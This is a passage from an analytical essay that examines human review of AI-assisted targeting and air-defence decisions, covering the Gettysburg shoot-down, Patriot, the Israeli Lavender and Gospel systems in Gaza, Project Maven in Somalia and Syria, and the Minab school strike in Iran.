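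As in the Tornado case, the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had failed. The ship's IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over without knowing about the IFF fault. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets were labelled "unknown" and that people aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

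The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to see that something was wrong, after noticing friendly tracks where the cruiser had reported a missile. The watch officer then took almost five minutes to give any order to stop. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, but also that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The navy relieved him of command. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, and officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet.

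The inquiry offers little evidence that alert flooding was the cause. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones during the attack, with reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A cruiser's crew can keep track of that many targets. The navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up about an error, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Still, the Houthis had tried to attack navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and a crew that expects missiles may be more likely to mistake an aircraft for one.

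Two incidents in the Iran war are much less clear. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian drones and missiles had been attacking ships and American forces. It went down after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary assessment quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). Pitas and Lang's *Another American aircraft brought down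 US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes this as the military's first public explanation of the loss. Neither incident yet provides evidence about automated advice.

### Could people keep up with a mass attack?

A strong argument for automatic modes is that operators may not have time to check every missile. If 20 missiles came into range within one minute and an operator needed 20 seconds to check each, the checks would take 400 seconds, a load of 6.7, and any missiles not checked in time would land. Hawley criticises how the army used Patriot, but he accepts that people who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in such an attack. American policy on autonomous weapons also makes an exception for defences of this kind.

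The base rate supports the same conclusion. If 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights are in the air, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 friendly flights produces an average of one false alert for every two such attacks, and more than 99.9 per cent of alerts are right. Checking each alert would lead to deaths and catch almost no errors. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, missiles were rare and there were many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for that war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

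Taking automation away has drawbacks too. After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Until then the batteries had done their main job well. The Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

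The hardest case is a mass attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft, which the Board expected to become more common. A commander can switch modes as conditions change, but Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence it. Hawley argues that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system. The army has added false classifications to its training and now teaches operators to question the software. But in tests of new software, crews made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

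### What carries over to planned strikes

These cases provide little evidence about the effects of volume, because about 60 batteries had only eleven engagements between them in a month. That is very different from a headquarters with 600 recommendations a day. General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An overloaded targeting officer has nearly the opposite problem, with decisions to make all day.

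The reasons for trusting the software also differ. A Patriot crew that hesitates may die, whereas staff who delay a strike on a bridge usually lose only time. Orders to "engage early" make sense for a missile one minute away, but a headquarters that does the same with a building accepts the risk of error without the urgency that justifies it. Among dynamic targets, a launcher about to fire on friendly troops puts staff in nearly the same position as a Patriot crew.

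Failures of identification carry over more directly to targeting. The Patriot crew treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, and a targeting team can make the same mistake with a building that is missing from the no-strike list. The transponder may be broken, or the list may be out of date. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check a source that does not have the same fault.

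## What is known about the approval of AI-recommended targets in Gaza?

Most of what outsiders know comes from Israeli soldiers and officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the Israeli military disputes the most serious parts of their accounts. Nobody has published an official inquiry like those that followed the Patriot and Gettysburg shoot-downs. The witnesses describe approving dozens of AI-recommended targets day after day, which the air-defence crews never had to do.

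The war began after Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the next 35 days by their own count, or about 430 a day. The average in the 2021 war was about 136 a day.

### Buildings, people and homes

Journalists have described three systems in detail. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other sites to attack, Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant, and Where's Daddy? sends an alert when a marked person enters their family home.

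Gospel combines the results of many algorithms that search satellite images, intercepted messages and other data. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's store of targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* casts doubt on whether the system is as sophisticated or autonomous as early reports suggested.

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and Local Call. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it searches for people with similar patterns of behaviour. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often can raise a person's score. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target, and a lower threshold produces more targets.

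The Where's Daddy? system tracks people officers have added to it. When it sends an alert that someone has come home, a targeting officer marks the house for bombing. On several occasions, houses were bombed when the intended target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time.

A strike on a suspected militant's home therefore required at least three judgements: whether the person was a militant, whether he was at home, and whether the expected deaths of others in the house were acceptable. The often-quoted figure of 20 seconds covers only the first judgement.

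### What the intelligence officers described

The 2023 investigation by +972 and Local Call drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It also quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who had said that the military used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI-based target centre produced 100 a day in 2021. The increase was probably smaller than these figures suggest. The military struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014. Preparing that many at 50 a year would have taken a century, so Kochavi was presumably counting a narrower category or describing an unusually slow period.

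One source who had worked at the centre said staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it, though neither source gave a time in seconds.

In April 2024, Abraham reported on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. Four of them said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had marked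 someone.

According to the sources, the only remaining check on suspected junior militants was to make sure that the person was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A senior officer identified as B. said that this check took about 20 seconds, since it is easy to tell a male voice from a female one. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, the officers had permission to bomb him, subject to an assessment of expected harm to civilians.

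B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice could not catch these errors, because the person using the phone was also male. Spending more time on the same check would not have caught more of them.

B.'s figures also cast doubt on the idea that he had no time. He said he checked dozens of people a day, and even 90 checks at 20 seconds each take only half an hour. He surely had other duties, but these checks alone did not fill his shift.

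### The Israeli military's reply

The military told +972 and Local Call that it did not use AI to incriminate people or keep a kill list of the kind the sources described. In its fullest reply, a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike targets in breach of international law.

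According to this account, Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion and any other relevant information. Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people the military may attack. Neither tool generates new intelligence, and neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

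The IDF describes three levels of human decision. A trained analyst identifies the target under a binding procedure, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Staff must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike, never of a whole category of targets. The IDF adds that the tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error.

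The military's reply contradicts the officers' account of the rules. The officers said the rules permitted adopting Lavender's lists and set fixed limits on civilian deaths for all junior targets, while the military says its procedures allow neither. The two accounts conflict less on the length of the checks, because the military does not say how long analysts spent on a target or how many targets they rejected. A requirement for independent examination also does not show how thorough that examination was in October 2023.

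In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Elliott suggests that both sides may be partly right. Elliott thinks the military correctly describes what the tools were for and how targeting was supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under the pressure of the first weeks. This is plausible, but it largely favours the officers, since the dispute is about whether the checks took place.

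### Was the 20-second check misreported?

*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post report drawing on conversations with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, gives a more varied account than the first set of interviews. According to the text in the NZ Herald, about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock early in the war, and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours.

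Even three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds. But the same article supports parts of Abraham's account. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person thought that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work" and that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

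Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the reports of seconds-long checks are probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only Dwoskin's article, which gives good reason to doubt that 20 seconds was typical but does not show that checks lasting seconds never happened. Their point about confidence levels is stronger, and it is compatible with the officers' testimony. If commanders had decided that a 90 per cent chance was enough, a reviewer who looked no further was following the policy.

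Elliott tried to estimate the lawyers' workload. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time. He thought careful review was implausible at that rate. But ten lawyers have a combined 600 minutes an hour, or nearly 17 minutes per target. By the load formula, they could have spent ten minutes reviewing each target (a load of 0.6) but not half an hour (1.8).

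The estimate also covers the wrong days for judging Lavender. According to Dwoskin, the military began the war with a target bank it had built over years and turned to Gospel when this ran low. Abraham reports that officers did not receive blanket approval to use Lavender until two weeks into the war. A former military lawyer named Cox wrote in a reply below Elliott's article that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that readers should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution.

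Cox's warning about sources is fair. The 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone, though several of Abraham's sources and one of Dwoskin's described the male-only check. The two articles may not be fully independent, because the same people may have spoken to both journalists. But an Israeli soldier who describes military technology without permission commits a crime, so anonymity does not suggest that the witnesses had something to hide.

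Abraham's sources also disagree about dates. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Others said the blanket approval came after about two weeks and the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands later. The sources may have worked in different units, but their disagreement makes it hard to say how many strikes followed a check only of whether the target was male.

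### How many people would Lavender have marked wrongly?

The reported figures imply that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people (10 per cent of 37,000). Both figures are disputed, since the military denies that Lavender's contents are a list of targets. The estimate covers people the system marked, not people the air force attacked, and there is no reliable public figure for how many were attacked.

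Even if the reported figures are correct, the true number of wrong markings could be quite different from 3,700. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The male-only check would have removed some of the wrong markings. If a quarter of the 3,700 were women, it would have removed 925 and left 2,775.

The threshold for marking someone as a Hamas operative matters more. B. said that the number of people marked changed with the definition of an operative and peaked at 37,000. When officers lowered the threshold, Lavender began to mark police and civil defence workers. People with lower scores are presumably less likely to be militants, so Lavender may have been less accurate at the peak than the 90 per cent found in the sample. At 80 per cent accuracy, 7,400 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly.

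If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 people, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300 militants. In 2023, +972 Magazine reported that Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Islamic Jihad's fighters would account for some of the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza, including junior ones whom Israel had not routinely tracked. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the accuracy was lower at the peak or that the military defined "militant" broadly.

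A broad definition of affiliation could also have inflated the sample's result. The checkers measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a wrongly marked civil defence worker as a correct identification.

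### What has come out since

Reporting from 2025 and 2026 has revealed more about the scale of the military's computing and the attitudes behind its use than about individual checks of targets. The Associated Press reviewed internal company information showing that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the October attack, according to Fortune (2025). The figure covers all AI use, so it cannot show how many targets the technology helped produce.

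The largest new body of testimony may be *NAZA*, a Guardian documentary in which 24 Israeli intelligence personnel describe the use of automated software and civilian death limits authorised in advance. This summary comes from Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), an openly partisan account, which also reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. Abraham had six witnesses, some of whom may also be among the 24.

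Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, individual approvals served partly to make a policy of mass bombing look like careful targeting, which is a more serious charge than carelessness. Proving it would require evidence of what commanders intended, and the speed of the approvals cannot show that.

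Legal criticism has also grown. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German news site Netzpolitik interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law. The title implies that the harm comes from the system's design rather than from tired reviewers. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions under operational pressure increasingly treat human judgement as a bottleneck to remove. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, Yossi Sariel, who led the Israeli signals intelligence unit that developed these tools, had described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

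### Too little time, too much trust or permissive orders?

If the officers' accounts are broadly accurate, reviewers might have approved targets quickly because too many arrived, because they trusted Lavender too much, or because their commanders had decided that little checking was necessary. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers helps with the first and training may help with the second, but neither changes the commanders' decision.

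The argument that officers were overloaded starts with the size of the target list. Before the war, officers assembled evidence on a few dozen senior militants one by one. The decision to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target expanded the list to tens of thousands. An officer who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that in war there is no time to assemble evidence this way for every target.

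Dwoskin's staffing figure allows a rough test. Suppose 100 of the 300 soldiers did nothing but vet Lavender's 37,000 markings, each working 12 hours a day:

| Length of each check | Total work | Time needed by 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 1.5 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 154 days |

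Investigating each person for five hours would have taken months, but checking each for half an hour would have taken about two weeks. These estimates are optimistic, because the same staff also had to review the buildings Gospel recommended, and not every soldier can judge Arabic-language intelligence. Even so, the number of markings alone did not force anyone to limit each check to 20 seconds.

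B. also said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold because superiors kept shouting for more targets. Another officer, C., said that the targets never ended and that another 36,000 were always waiting. These accounts could both be true if the number of targets depended on the threshold. Either way, B. was describing pressure to find more targets rather than an excess of targets to read.

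Trust in the system played some part in approvals. B. said that staff checked more at first and stopped after finding the system was usually right, much as Manzey's students checked less when alarms were right 90 per cent of the time. B. also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Analysts could open the information behind a prediction, unlike the people whose robot adviser was guessing.

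Automation bias does not fully explain these officers' behaviour, because they knew that about one in ten of Lavender's markings was wrong. They described accepting that error rate for junior targets, but one thought the extra work was worthwhile when the target was a senior commander. Someone who merely overtrusted Lavender would have had no reason to treat the two differently. Dwoskin reports that senior Israeli commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so automation bias is also a poor explanation for their decisions.

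The evidence for permissive orders is the strongest of the three, partly because it does not depend on the accounts of Lavender. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found that, immediately after the October 2023 attack, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to a summary in GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. The military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger, according to Dawn. On 9 October, the military's spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that month that each killed at least 15 people.

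An invented example shows how much the rules could matter compared with errors in identification. Suppose the air force bombs the homes of 100 men whom Lavender has marked. Ten of the men are not militants, and each strike also kills five civilians. The strikes therefore kill 510 civilians, including the ten men. A perfect check of identity would prevent ten strikes and save 60 people, but the other 450 would still die because the rules allowed their deaths.

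The assessment of civilian harm could also be automated. A soldier told Dwoskin that in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts estimated occupancy by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower. If the estimate was 25 per cent or less of the usual population, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider the strike. A building that normally housed 40 people could therefore get a green light with ten still inside, or more if some were children without phones. The commander might have relied on an inaccurate estimate however long he took to approve the strike.

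Orders do not explain everything. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling. Overload may also have shaped the orders, since commanders relaxed the old procedure because it was too slow for the tens of thousands of junior militants they had decided to pursue. If so, the flood of targets caused careless approvals through a change in the rules, without exhausting any individual reviewer.

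Records that the Israeli military presumably holds could separate these causes:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Checks became longer when fewer recommendations arrived or more reviewers were on shift |
| Too much trust | Reviewers had time and instructions to look further but approved targets despite contrary evidence in the file |
| Permissive orders | Checking fell across many units soon after a dated order, even on quiet days |

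The most useful records would be time-stamped logs of which files each reviewer opened and which recommendations they rejected. The sample of several hundred would also help if it came with the definition of "militant" that the checkers used. If the logs showed that analysts routinely examined independent evidence and rejected many of Lavender's markings, the military's account would be right and the 20-second check would be an exception.

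## What do US strikes from Somalia to Iran show?

Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, that civilian deaths from American strikes in Somalia roughly tripled in the two years after Project Maven's software arrived there. The software is only one of several possible causes. Individual strikes show more about how mistakes get past reviewers, above all the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An American analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier.

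### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's book on the programme, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase that American special forces used in Somalia, in December 2017. This early version used computer-vision models to detect objects in drone video, and Palantir had not yet joined the project. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the analysis, and the last row is derived from them.

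| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths in the increase reflect a higher toll per strike.

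The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be chance. If the true risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Even a change too large to be chance would not show that Maven caused it, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi names all these factors. Each could plausibly have raised the number of strikes or the deaths per strike without any new software.

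The timing also suggests that policy mattered. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the designation. If Airwars' list is similar, more than half of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in its last nine months, so the surge had begun before Maven arrived.

According to Common Dreams, American forces launched 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 and only 51 in the four years of Joe Biden's presidency, when the Pentagon was expanding Maven. ProPublica cites counts of 21 strikes in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. This sixfold increase in about a year came long after Maven's introduction and is more easily explained by the change of president than by the software.

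The death counts are disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while US Africa Command had acknowledged two. Common Dreams gives a later Airwars range of 92 to 167 since 2007. The minimum of that range is lower than the 104 deaths in the four years that Shabibi compared, so Airwars has presumably added cases or changed what it includes. The recent surge will be harder to study because the command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

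A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and in the same places. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm. The analysis does support a narrower point against advocates of AI targeting. The Somali record contains no evidence that Maven made strikes safer, and if Maven did, the looser rules hid the improvement.

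There is reason to doubt that it did. Manson writes that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

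None of this is evidence that alert flooding occurred in Somalia or led to careless approvals there. The 153 strikes come to about one every five days, which left time to check each one. Analysts may have faced a flood of detections, but no published data show how many they received or how long they spent reviewing them.

### A vehicle near Barisha

A case from Syria shows the effect of a single Maven alert more clearly. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home with two friends from a day's work at an olive press.

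Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying the three men. Helicopters killed both of Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

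This detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy, because there was a vehicle. But the software had not determined who was in it or whether they were a threat. A commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid, and may have had good reason to fear that a nearby vehicle was bringing fighters. If Barakat's account is right, the commander drew the wrong conclusion from the alert.

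Maven probably made a difference here, since people had overlooked the vehicle and might otherwise have let it pass. But this was one alert, and a commander can misjudge an alert even when there is no flood of them. The commander needed to watch the vehicle itself for a minute, or to have some way to stop and inspect it, and more surveillance of the compound would not have helped.

### A school on a former base

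The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran, stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The building had once belonged to the base. More than a decade before the war, the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families.

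The change was easy to see. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images showed walls between the school and the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. ProPublica reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. Reuters found that the school also had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, carried by The Business Standard).

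At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Nobody had linked that tool to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still listed it as a naval facility.

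That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, but its age alone probably doesn't explain the mistake. An image from about 2019 would date from the year the analyst noticed the changes, several years after the building became a school, so it may well have shown the walls and the playground. If so, reviewers either did not look closely at it or trusted the database entry over what they saw.

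### From the target list to the attack

The Pentagon has not published the recommendation or the approvals for this target, so the best available account describes normal practice. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign say the compound would have been a planned target and had probably been on a list that the US has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it.

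Maven's role in the school strike is unclear. Klare reports that, according to officials, the system helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the Iran campaign. The Decoder reports that the military ran Anthropic's language model Claude inside Maven, and that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes that AI proposed the school as a target. The building was already in the target database, so no computer-vision model had to find it, but Maven may have moved it up the list or matched it with a missile.

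Human reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also ask the intelligence agencies to vet targets. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting for this target.

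American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). At around ten, staff at the Minab school started calling parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

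The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10.45, an hour into the campaign. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting next to the school. A Tomahawk has no crew aboard to check the target one last time.

The US has come close to accepting responsibility for the strike but has not done so. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an early Pentagon finding that blamed an American "targeting error". *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Trump said weeks later that he had not read the Pentagon's report: "I don't think it was us."

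### How many people died?

Estimates of the death toll from the Iran school bombing range from 156 to 180. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure, 156, including 120 pupils, according to Shalev. Airwars estimates 157 to 168 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 168. Early American news reports were higher, with Turse and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) both giving at least 175 in March. A press article excerpted in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* gives 175 to 180.

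Airwars has the firmest basis for its minimum death toll, because its researchers spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name. These were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and five were parents. The incident record covers the school and an adjacent pharmacy and lists at least 95 wounded (Airwars, 2026). Counting bodies was unreliable because the explosions left many beyond recognition. Doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 deaths on the first day and expected the true number to be higher.

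### Old data, hurried review or missing staff

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That makes it unlikely that a missile aimed at the base went astray. The missile hit its planned target, so the mistake happened before launch.

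The mission, a panel of independent experts chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published its report in September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly. The mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in the two strikes, 22 of them in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Its findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them. Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

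Albergotti's sources blame people, saying that intelligence staff failed to recognise changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can compare images and search far more material than a human team.

The later discovery of the analyst's note supports the first part of this account. Similar mistakes happened before Maven. In 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for over an hour, killing two dozen patients and 14 staff. ProPublica reports that a military investigation blamed multiple human and system errors.

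The second part is more doubtful. Software might well have found the school if it had compared current and old images or searched the web, but it would have repeated the error if it had taken its label from the target database. Albergotti also calls the changes in the images "subtle", which is hard to reconcile with a playground and sports markings. The sources spoke in March, before the details of the inquiry emerged, and described what reviewers would usually do, so their accounts cannot show how carefully anyone reviewed this target.

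Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg a broader explanation, according to Chennamkulath's summary of the Bloomberg report. They described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence and a wrong classification, as well as compressed targeting timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. This is the strongest published support for the view that speed contributed, because the officials knew what investigators had found. However, it is a second-hand summary of an unpublished document. "Compressed" could mean that reviewers had two days for the whole list or two minutes for this building, and "reliance" on AI could mean anything from sorting files to choosing targets.

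The inquiry would help settle this, but the Pentagon has kept it secret. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 24 September and appears not to have done so by early December.

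ProPublica's reporting points to staff cuts in the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon built up the programme from 2022, with about 200 staff, but former personnel say about 90 per cent of it has gone. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and the command later refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. That roughly fits the cut to a third that an official described to The Economist. Under the abandoned plan, months before the war these staff would have started to map where Iranian civilians lived, worked and studied, and they would have updated the no-strike list.

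That work could easily have found a school that was on public maps. But the error predated the cuts. Wes Bryant, who joined the programme's central office in 2024, says it was well known at the time that the no-strike list was out of date. The wrong entry had therefore gone uncorrected while the office was fully staffed. The cuts forced Bryant out, and he is a vocal critic of the administration. The programme's opponents argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that extra oversight might discourage commanders from adapting quickly.

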